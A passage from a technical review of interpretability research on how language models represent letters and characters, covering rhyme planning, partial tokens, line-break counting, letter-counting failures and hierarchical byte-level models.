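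A head's behavior also depends on the prompt. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 Small, one of the letter mover heads for acronyms, has weights that copy 88% of names. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's output promoted only 23% of the names. When the prompt gave examples of copying names, its output promoted 92%.

The same method found heads whose weights map a word to its first letter, a mapping the acronym experiments on GPT-2 Small couldn't test. Elhelo and Geva asked Pythia 6.9B to begin spelling single-token words. Ablating 66 of these heads lowered its accuracy from 100% to 0%, while ablating random other heads left it at 100%. Ablating the 66 heads also lowered accuracy on two unrelated tasks from 97% to 85%, so the damage wasn't entirely specific to letters. In Llama 3.1 70B, ablating 250 such heads lowered accuracy only from 100% to 92%, so the larger model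 must have other ways to find the letter.

### Setting a word's ending in advance

Rhyme tests whether a model can fix part of a word before it chooses the word. Anthropic researchers had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes at the end of a couplet's first line, before it writes the second. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the residual stream at one position over many lines with each ending, and used the difference as a steering vector:

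$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

They then added $s$ at that position while the model wrote the second line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. This is weak evidence that the models choose a rhyme in advance, because the vector at a word such as "wing" also encodes how the word sounds. Changing that vector may have the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, and the model could still retrieve the sound only when it has to produce the rhyming word. Steering at the newline after the word is a better test because a newline has no sound. This had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

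Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information a probe can extract at the newline with the information the model uses. A linear probe could predict the rhyming word from the newline's vector, an average of eight tokens before that word appeared. In Gemma 3, the probe did better at the newline than at the first token of the second line, by 11 points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. It also did clearly better at the newline in the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models.

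The researchers then replaced the vectors at one position, in every layer, with those from a line with a different ending. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new ending.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
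| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended much on the newline. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama 3 70B is larger and doesn't. So in most of the models, a probe can read information about the rhyme at the newline, but the model barely uses that information to produce the second line.

In Gemma 3 27B, patching one layer at a time showed information moving from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced the move to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Path patching through all five produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's whole vector in the best layer. Patching three or fewer had almost no effect. All these figures come from only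 five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Maar and colleagues studied the next step, from the newline to the second line, in Gemma 2 9B. Heads 30.3 and 31.15 attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the next token mainly near the end of the line. In four couplets, patching only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering vector's effect on the logit difference. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the rhyme information into scores for particular tokens.

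Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, identified features that represent rhymes in Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models represent a rhyme in parts. For a line ending in "stayed", one feature represents the vowel and another the final "d". The features respond to many spellings of a sound, and most of the tokens that activate them are subwords.

Qwen 3 retrieves these sounds late, near the end of the second line. There, "near end of line" features make attention heads attend back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme features forward. The model then outputs a word that fits, such as "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme features and boosted those for another rhyme, the 14B model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Smaller models were harder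 to steer and rhymed less often.

The two groups disagree about whether the coming rhyme shapes the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had each model finish the second line again. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen compared second lines written with and without steering, and found that the steered lines led to the new rhyme no better than the unsteered ones. Part of the difference may come from the interventions, because Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. In a few cases in the larger models, they did find that a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night".

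The evidence is clearer over shorter distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen 3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and boosting them helped the 4B and 8B models write "an" where they had previously failed to. Maar and colleagues likewise shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by steering towards a different noun at the end of the question.

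### When a prompt stops inside a token

A model can have the right word available and still fail to write its next piece. Xu and colleagues, who gave the "processin" example, call this the partial token problem. It arises when splitting the prompt and its continuation separately gives different tokens from splitting them together:

$$\text{tokens}(\text{prompt}) + \text{tokens}(\text{continuation}) \neq \text{tokens}(\text{prompt} + \text{continuation})$$

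The end of a prompt forces a token boundary, and if that boundary almost never occurs in training, it lowers the probability the model assigns to the right continuation. In the "processin" example, the Llama 3.2 model assigned "natural language processing" a probability of about 5 in 100 million with the usual tokens, and a probability about 30 million times lower with a token boundary before the "g".

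English prompts usually avoid the problem, because tokens don't cross the space between words and most prompts end with a complete word. Chat systems avoid it by placing special tokens between the prompt and the answer. But Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14 to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. Long German compounds and runs of punctuation in code cause similar mismatches.

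To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and gave them the beginning of the copy. They compared copies that stopped at a natural boundary inside a token with copies that stopped slightly earlier, at the start of that token. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 32B.

| Text | Accuracy when the prompt stops inside a token | Accuracy when it stops before the token | Typical reduction in the correct token's probability |
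|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | About 1,800 times |
| German | 16.4% | 89.5% | About 740 times |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% | About 1,900 times |

The reduction varied widely between models, from about 10 times for Gemma 3 4B on code to the figures above, but accuracy always fell by at least 60 points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more precisely how the tokenizer splits text, so they predict with more confidence that the correct piece won't come next.

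Token induction heads may fail at this task even though the answer is in the prompt, because they need an earlier copy of the current token and the original sentence may not contain one. In Chinese, for example, "is a" can be a single token. If the copy stops after "is", its last token doesn't match the combined token in the original. Some heads can match a fragment with a whole word, as in the "Ralph" example from Elhage and colleagues, but they can learn this only for splits that occur in training. This explanation fits what is known about copying heads, but Xu and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

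Changing how the prompt is given to the model can solve the problem without further training. Token healing removes the prompt's last token and restricts the model to continuations that begin with the removed characters. Removing one token isn't always enough. For "processin", it removes "in" but leaves " process", which is also part of the token " processing". Token healing scored 99.1% on Chinese and 94.1% on code, but only 83.2% on German. ByteSampler instead accounts for every valid sequence of tokens that covers the prompt, including those whose last token extends past its end. It scored 100% on all three and needed at most 1.17 extra runs of the model per prompt on average. Since neither method changes the model's weights, the model must already have had the information to continue correctly, and the forced token boundary prevented it from using that information.

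## Counting characters in a line and letters in a word

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, researchers can often still read the right count from its internal vectors. Models do much better at a related task, deciding whether the next word will fit on the current line. Both tasks depend on facts about characters that the model doesn't receive directly. Researchers have traced most of the steps from input to answer in the line-break task, which makes it a useful comparison for letter counting, where the right count seems not to reach the answer.

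### Adding up token lengths

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a fixed maximum line width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line will break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

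In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42 with the word "called", and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, that word needs 10 characters, and only 8 remain. The line should break when

$$\ell_{\text{next}} > k - i$$

where $k$ is the line width, $i$ the number of characters so far and $\ell_{\text{next}}$ the length of the next word.

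The model has to work out all three numbers, starting from the token embeddings, which encode how many characters each token has. To find $i$, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. A single attention head can't simply add them, because its attention weights sum to one, which makes its output a weighted average.

Heads in the first layer get around this by using the previous newline as a marker. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over as many as $r$ recent tokens. The share that goes to the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. If $\mu$ is the average token length, about 4 characters, the head's estimate of the count is roughly

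$$\hat{\imath} \approx \begin{cases} s\,\mu & \text{if all its attention is on the newline}\\ (s+r)\,\mu & \text{if none of it is}\end{cases}$$

The head then corrects this estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Head 0.1, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. By this formula, its estimate starts near 16 characters and levels off between 32 and 48.

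Other heads cover other ranges, and the residual stream adds their outputs. Five heads in the first layer predicted the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. GPT-2 Small seems to use attention to the start token in a similar way when locating the first word of an acronym.

Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line with ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. The curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct without the very long vectors that large counts would need if the count grew along one direction.

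Two experiments showed that the model uses this curve. When the researchers removed its main dimensions from an early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and barely changed elsewhere. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by swapping one average for another:

$$x \leftarrow x - \bar{x}_{42} + \bar{x}_{c}$$

Here $\bar{x}_c$ is the average vector for a count of $c$. Making this swap in three early layers at the last two tokens changed whether the model broke the line. Swapping only the six-dimensional part was enough to cause this change.

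### Comparing the count with the line width

The newline at the end of each line stores that line's width. "Boundary heads" compare this width with the current line's character count to compute how much room is left.

Boundary heads compare the character count with the line width through their QK circuits. In the residual stream, the curve for counts and the curve for widths don't line up usefully. A boundary head's QK weights rotate them so that a count of $i$ matches a width slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any line width, so the model doesn't need a separate head for each width.

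A single boundary head can't precisely estimate how many characters are left in the line. For example, one head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line, and their summed outputs distinguish all the distances that matter. When the researchers changed the model's estimate of the remaining space in the "aluminum" example, the newline prediction changed too.

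About a third of the way through the network, features indicate that the end of the line is close, regardless of the next word. In much later layers, "break predictor" features combine this with the expected word. In the "aluminum" example, the strongest inputs to one of these features were a boundary feature and a "say aluminum" feature. The model therefore identifies the next word and uses its length before outputting either that word or a line break.

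About 90% of the way through the model's layers, the vectors for remaining space and for the next word's length vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When the model adds them, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier built this way scored 0.91 at predicting newlines, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its errors occur because the model predicted a different word from the one that followed.

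Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They also made their most precise interventions on a single prompt.

### Text that disrupts the count

If this explanation is right, anything that draws the counting heads away from the newline should disrupt the line break. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text and found that some of the heads also attend to "@@", which in records of changes to source code marks a place where it might make sense to restart the count.

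Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the lines, disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower its probability more.

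This is good evidence, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error they otherwise had little reason to look for. It isn't conclusive, since a code symbol might also make the model less sure that it is reading wrapped prose. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in the text would separate the two explanations.

### Models that can't count letters

Datta and colleagues studied a task that sounds easier, counting how many times a letter appears in a word. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The models scored close to that, and instruction-tuned versions scored around 40%.

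The models barely counted. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. These patterns also explain some errors that look like difficulties with particular letters. For example, Qwen and Gemma did badly when the letter was at both ends of the word because such a letter occurs at least twice, so "1" is always wrong.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count at every layer, with separate probes for each letter. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on where the probe looked:

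| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Its count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Its count in the whole word | Below 80% |

They conclude that the model computes the count at the word's position and loses some of that information before the answer. The comparison between the last two rows supports this. The drop from the first row to the second is harder to interpret, because counting a letter in one token is easier than counting it in a whole word.

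### Why no counting head stood out

Datta and colleagues used activation patching between pairs of prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both to trace how the count moves through the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, information moved from the word and the letter to later positions between the middle and late layers. Patching the attention output of any one layer restored less than 5% of the preference for the right answer, and the effects were scattered over many layers. They found no interpretable attention patterns in the heads with the largest effects. They conclude that, unlike GPT-2 Small with its letter mover heads, the model has no head that specialises in carrying letter information.

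The line-break study suggests another explanation. Many heads each contribute part of Haiku's character count, so patching them one at a time might also have produced weak and scattered effects. Gurnee and colleagues began with probing and patching but made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the mechanism only after using features to work out what to look for. Letter counting may likewise involve groups of heads that single-head patching can't identify.

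Even if such heads exist, counting letters is harder for the model than predicting line breaks. Each token contributes only its length to a line-break prediction, but it could contribute a different number to a letter count for each letter of the alphabet, and the prompt determines which number matters. Line breaks are also common in training text, while questions about letters are rare. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict line breaks given enough context.

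The two studies aren't a controlled comparison, because Haiku is a different model from the ones that failed at letter counting. But Gurnee and colleagues published an attribution graph of a line-break prompt for Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that scored near chance on letter counting. Testing that model thoroughly on both tasks would show how much of the contrast comes from the task.

### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

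Datta and colleagues argue that the models often work out the right count and then suppress it. Their main evidence comes from the logit lens, applied to about 100 prompts that each model answered wrongly. At each stage they measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

and treated an increase as suppression. The table shows how much different parts of two models widened the gap, in percentage points.

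| Part of the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, MLP | 4 | Negligible |
| Last layer, attention heads | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last layer, MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

These figures show where the wrong answer gains its lead over the correct one, but suppression is only one possible reason. Because the researchers chose prompts the model got wrong, the gap had to be positive by the end. In the earlier layers, the lens may give every digit a probability near zero, so the gap starts small. A model that never computed the count and began to favor "1" only in its last layers would produce the same pattern.

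The gap can also widen while the right answer becomes more likely, if the wrong answer's probability rises faster. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen's last layer raised the probability of its default answer by about 30 points. In the table, that layer widened the gap by 17 points. If the two figures are comparable, the right answer's probability must have risen by about 13 points.

Patching gives limited support. One head that the researchers place in Qwen's last layer had a negative restoration score of 10 to 15%, so its output from the clean run made the right answer less likely. But these tests used only prompts where the model had scored the right count above the average of the two main alternatives. Since Qwen nearly always answers "1", the right answer to most of those prompts was probably "1". The head therefore makes the right answer less likely in cases where the model tends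 to succeed anyway. GPT-2 Small also has heads that reduce the right answer's lead when it correctly completes a sentence with a name, so such heads don't necessarily cause failures.

A direct test would ablate the late MLPs on prompts the model gets wrong and check whether the right count appears. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports this kind of experiment for lists of repeated tokens in small Llama models. It found that a late MLP overwrites a correct count when the list has a certain format. In one set of tests, ablation moved the output towards the right answer for every count tried. But in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the layer 14 MLP only replaced one wrong answer with another.

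Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tried a similar intervention on larger models that were counting the words in a list. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B tend to answer with a nearby even number when the right answer is odd. Reversing the output of a late MLP and halving its size corrected 20% of these errors in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. Across all the lists given to Qwen, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong. Late MLPs clearly affect Qwen's answers, but in these experiments they weren't suppressing a correct count that researchers could recover just by weakening their output.

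### A readable count may not be usable

The suppression claim also assumes that the model could have used the count a probe recovers. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, which rules out memorisation but not reliance on general clues such as word length.

Acharya and colleagues measured how much such clues matter. In their first version of a letter-counting task, length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. Probes did better than simple facts about the word in only 2 of 16 models. They then balanced the words for length, repeated letters and the letter being counted. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes beat the simple facts in 14 models, by up to 26 points. The models' vectors therefore contain real information about counts, but an ordinary probe's accuracy can greatly exaggerate how much.

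On the balanced task, the probes were also only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. This gap is much smaller than the one Datta and colleagues found between their probes and their models' near-chance answers. The worked examples may have helped the models by showing them what kind of answer to give.

Another possibility is that the model represents the count in a form that its output layer doesn't use. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested this by having models count objects in a passage, count characters, add numbers and find the length of a list. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes predicted the number of objects almost perfectly, but the direction they used was nearly perpendicular to the rows of the unembedding matrix that score the digits. Garcia argues that the model represents the count but can't output it.

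This can't be the whole explanation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and later layers would normally convert an early count into an output. After Garcia fine-tuned the model until it usually counted correctly, the early count direction was just as close to perpendicular to the digit rows. The probes also read the average vector at the objects' positions, not the vector at the end of the prompt, so the count, or the information needed to compute it, may have been available at the objects' positions without reaching the position of the answer.

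### Repairing the transfer

Garcia compared two repairs that help distinguish a transfer problem from an output problem. One retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9. This raised accuracy at counting objects from 13.7% to 60.7% when Garcia scored only the next token and allowed only digits. Accuracy was 60.3% when the next token could be anything in the vocabulary, but 0% when the model had to write out its answer freely.

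The other repair used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. It was applied to the attention heads' queries, which control which positions a head attends to, and values, which control what information it moves. After training on a mixture of object counting, character counting and addition, the model answered correctly 83.1% of the time in free text. Before training, it had scored 7.2% at counting objects. This result is consistent with the original model failing to move information between positions, but the training may also have taught it a new way to count.

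The repair worked less well for letters than for objects. When the model counted characters, the right digit typically rose in the last layer from about 32,000th place among all tokens to 16th, whereas it rose to first when the model counted objects.

A different approach is to give the model more spelling information from the start. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* does this by building each token's embedding partly from its characters:

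$$e(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\mathrm{RoPE}\big(e_{b_j},\, j\big)\right]$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}(t)$ is an ordinary token embedding, and $e_{b_j}$ is a learned vector for the token's $j$th byte, which for English text is its $j$th letter. RoPE rotates that vector to mark the letter's position in the token, and $\alpha$ keeps the two parts at a similar size. This adds only 256 vectors to the model and almost no computation.

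The researchers trained models with and without these embeddings on the same text in the same order. The table shows how their largest models, with about 900 million parameters, performed on spelling tasks when given three worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling-aware embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given place | 10.3% | 16.2% |
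| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified model answered 3. But the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong. On the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards. Better access to letters evidently helps, but the model still has to select, combine and order them.

The new embeddings also improved the prediction of ordinary text by about as much as 8% more computation would. About three quarters of that gain remained when the researchers gave each token the spelling of a random other token, so most of it doesn't come from correct spelling. They didn't report how this version did on the counting task, so the better counting may still come from the letters.

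### Letter counting in current models

The best-known failures are now partly out of date. According to Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, most models in 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. *Spelling Bee Embeddings* includes screenshots from November 2025 in which the leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry", but misspelling the word or adding a distracting remark could still lead to a wrong answer. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question.

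In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon got wrong answers when they asked about "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs found that Google's AI Overview still suggested there were p's in "Google".

Such examples prove that errors still happen, but not how often. A single correct answer is also weak evidence, because models can answer the same easy question differently on different attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer an easy question correctly on every attempt, in which the best model scored 92.4%. No comparable public test appears to measure letter counting in the newest frontier models.

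The closest systematic evidence is about counting all the characters in a string. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, some with written reasoning and some without. The table shows the models' accuracy on English words when they were given no worked examples.

| Tokens in the word | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
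|---|---|---|
| One | 97.7% | 100% |
| Six or more | 46.2% | 75% |

Words with more tokens are also usually longer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. The two columns also include different models, so the benefit of reasoning is uncertain. In one direct comparison on a different task, recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

Larger models did better at counting characters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy after four worked examples rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 95.8% with 27 billion. Even so, the models almost always failed to extract the text between two character positions in a long document, with a best score of 6.75%. Haiku's early estimate of its place in a line was typically off by about five characters, which may be good enough for many line breaks but not for finding an exact character.

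Written reasoning should help a model count letters. If the model first spells the word out, each letter becomes its own token, so it no longer has to recover letters from the word's vector while it counts. It still has to add up the matching letters correctly. Landymore (2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*) described a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but still insisted that it contained three e's. An OpenAI employee said that voice mode had answered with an older model, GPT-Live-1, without passing the question to a stronger one.

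## Models built with separate word and letter stages

A token-based model has to learn how to get from a word to its letters. Some researchers build this step into the network instead. Their models read and write bytes, which in English text are nearly always single characters, and use separate parts for letters and words. The word-level vector therefore has a known location, so it is easier to study the information that passes through it.

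### From letters to a word and back

In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) split text into words at whitespace, which stays attached to the word before it. Three transformers then process the words. The sizes below are for their largest model, which uses about as much computation as a token-based model with 7 billion parameters.

| Part | Input | Output | Size |
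|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A start marker and the letters of one word | One vector for the word | 4 layers, 55 million parameters |
| Backbone | The vectors of all words so far | A vector that predicts the next word | 36 layers, 9.2 billion parameters |
| Decoder | The predicted vector and the next word's letters so far | A score for every possible next byte | 4 layers, 55 million parameters |

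If word $i$ has letters with embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and $m$ is the embedding of the start marker, the encoder $E$ computes

$$e_i = \big[E(m, c_1, \dots, c_n)\big]_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the model keeps only the vector at the marker. The encoder has no causal mask, so the marker can attend to every letter. The backbone $B$ then predicts the next word:

$$p_i = W_D\,\big[B(W_E e_1, \dots, W_E e_i)\big]_i$$

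The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ convert between the 1,024 numbers in a letter-level vector and the 4,608 in a backbone vector. Finally, the decoder $D$ scores the $j$th letter of the next word from $p_i$ and the letters before it, $c'_1, \dots, c'_{j-1}$:

$$\text{logits}_j = \big[D(p_i, c'_1, \dots, c'_{j-1})\big]_j$$

Suppose the text so far is "The quick brown fox jumps over the " and the next word is "lazy":

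1. The encoder turns each of the seven words into a vector. For the last one, it reads the marker, "t", "h", "e" and the space.
2. The backbone reads the seven vectors. Its output at "the " is the predicted vector for the next word.
3. The decoder reads that vector and writes "l".
4. It reads the vector and "l", and writes "a". It continues with "z", "y" and a space, then produces the marker again, which ends the word.
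5. The encoder reads the finished word "lazy ", and the backbone predicts the word after it.

If the prompt stops at "the la", the decoder starts with "l" and "a" already in place. In a test of this prompt, the model continued with "zy dog", while a token-based model trained on the same data repeated "la". The hierarchical design avoids the partial token problem because it has no token boundary in the middle of a word.

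Training uses only the error on each letter, so the predicted vector doesn't have to contain a spelling. It could identify one or more likely words, and the decoder could then produce the spelling. The researchers found signs of this split when they varied the sizes of the parts. For the same amount of computation, larger letter modules slightly improved the prediction of single bytes, while a larger backbone improved the prediction of whole words. Neitemeier and colleagues point out that a decoder can get better at finishing words from their first letters without the model getting better at choosing words.

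The design works well on ordinary text, where the largest model predicted 39.0% of words correctly, compared with 39.2% for its token-based counterpart. Splitting the text at word boundaries also seems to help. In a smaller model, using blocks of eight bytes instead of words lowered byte-prediction accuracy from 83.7% to 82.6%.

### Why reading letters doesn't guarantee spelling

The decoder can attend to the letters of the word it is writing, but not to those of earlier words. In "table : t a b", each spaced-out letter counts as a word, so to continue with "l", the model has to recover that letter from the single vector the encoder made for "table". This is much the same problem that a token-based model faces, except that the encoder had access to the letters when it made the vector.

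Published scores suggest that this access isn't enough. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested a released 7-billion-parameter model of this design on the CUTE benchmark. It scored 54.2%, compared with 56.9% for Olmo 3 7B, a token-based model. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) ran a more controlled comparison by training small models from scratch. They used 12 of CUTE's tasks, which include spelling, checking whether a word contains a letter, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters or words. An example of insertion, from *StochasTok* (2025), is to add "b" after every "e" in "there", which gives "thebreb".

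In Edman and Fraser's hierarchical models, a word-level layer updates only the vectors at spaces and leaves the others unchanged. Later byte-level layers can still use those unchanged vectors, so the letters of earlier words remain available. A layer's attention and MLP can also work at different levels, which let Edman and Fraser test the two separately.

The 12-layer models were first trained on a billion words of ordinary text. Training then continued on either CUTE examples alone or ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples mixed in. The hierarchical models in the table differ only in their middle ten layers.

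| Model | CUTE score after CUTE examples alone | CUTE score after mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level throughout | 94.0% | 31.2% |
| Word-level attention and MLPs | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Byte-level attention, word-level MLPs | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| Word-level attention, byte-level MLPs | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Token-based model, for comparison | 35.5% | 23.1% |

Edman and Fraser conclude that byte-level attention is the main requirement for manipulating characters. This fits the fact that only attention moves information between positions. Copying with an induction head takes at least two attention layers, and a model with byte-level attention only in its first and last layers has only two such layers.

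Each row in these ablations is a separate model trained under its own constraints, so the results show what helps a model learn the tasks rather than which parts a trained model uses. Byte-level MLPs also contribute. The model with byte-level attention and word-level MLPs spelled about 99% of words correctly, as did the fully byte-level model, but it got only 29.5% of letter insertions right, compared with 91.4% for the fully byte-level model.

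The fully byte-level model also uses more computation, which could explain part of its lead but not all of it, because the 12-layer byte-level model scored higher on average than some 24-layer hierarchical models trained with about eight times as much computation. Computation doesn't explain the contrast between attention and MLPs either, since those two models train at similar speeds.

The gap between hierarchical and byte-level models narrows with scale if the training is focused. After training on CUTE examples alone, the 24-layer byte-level model scored 97.5%, and a hierarchical model with one byte-level layer, 18 word-level layers and five more byte-level layers scored 92.0%. After mixed training, the byte-level model scored 55.8%, the token-based model 33.1% and the hierarchical model 17.8%. The hierarchical model can therefore learn these tasks, but it seems to need more concentrated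 training. It trained about twice as fast as the byte-level model.

The paper also recommends alternating word-level and byte-level layers. This advice is less well supported, because the paper's main tables and appendix assign some scores to different arrangements. For example, the main table gives a 12-layer score of 37.8% to the model with word-level layers in the middle, while the appendix gives it to the alternating model. The scores for attention and MLPs are the same in both.

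Other hierarchical models do better than token-based ones on some character tasks. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports that one such model spelled 97.3% of words correctly, compared with 91.5% for a token-based model, but did slightly worse at inserting letters (7.8% compared with 9.6%). In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two 350-million-parameter models on the same text. After fine-tuning on CharBench, the model that grouped bytes into fixed blocks scored 53.7% and the token-based model scored 40.0%. However, the token-based model predicted ordinary text about 5% better and answered more factual questions correctly.

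### Word-like groups in a plain byte model

A byte model without built-in word layers may still learn to group letters. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models in which every layer works on single bytes. After fine-tuning that included CUTE-style tasks, their billion-parameter model scored 99.6% on CUTE, compared with 76.4% for a token-based model of the same size.

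Researchers asked the byte model to copy strings such as "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily". The middle layers showed a pattern resembling detokenization: attention concentrated near the last letter of each word, even though the strings had no spaces, and returned to the same position while the model wrote several letters in a row.

To test whether later layers can work from such vectors alone, the researchers averaged the prompt's vectors over groups of about four bytes and ran layers 21 to 27 of the 28-layer model on these averages, without retraining. Performance stayed close to normal on most tasks, but compressing earlier layers reduced it more. The method did keep the byte-level vectors, though, and added each group's update back to them afterwards.

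The same averaging harmed the token-based model in nearly every range of layers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that only byte models tolerate averaging. But averaging four tokens merges about 18 characters, often several words, so it is a much harsher test than averaging four bytes. The result doesn't show that token-based models lack word-level stages.

### Predicting several letters from one vector

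In the design by Neitemeier and colleagues, the decoder reads each letter it has written before it chooses the next, so its success doesn't show how much of the spelling the predicted vector determines. In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026) built a model that comes closer to testing this, although their aim was to generate text faster.

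Their model has 373 million parameters and learns to divide text into segments of about three bytes, which are usually shorter than words. A large module predicts a vector for the next segment, and two output heads turn that vector into text. The first head predicts one byte in the usual way, and the second predicts the following bytes all at once. The second head's input is a copy of the segment's vector for each byte it predicts, so it can't use any of the new bytes, including the one the first head just produced.

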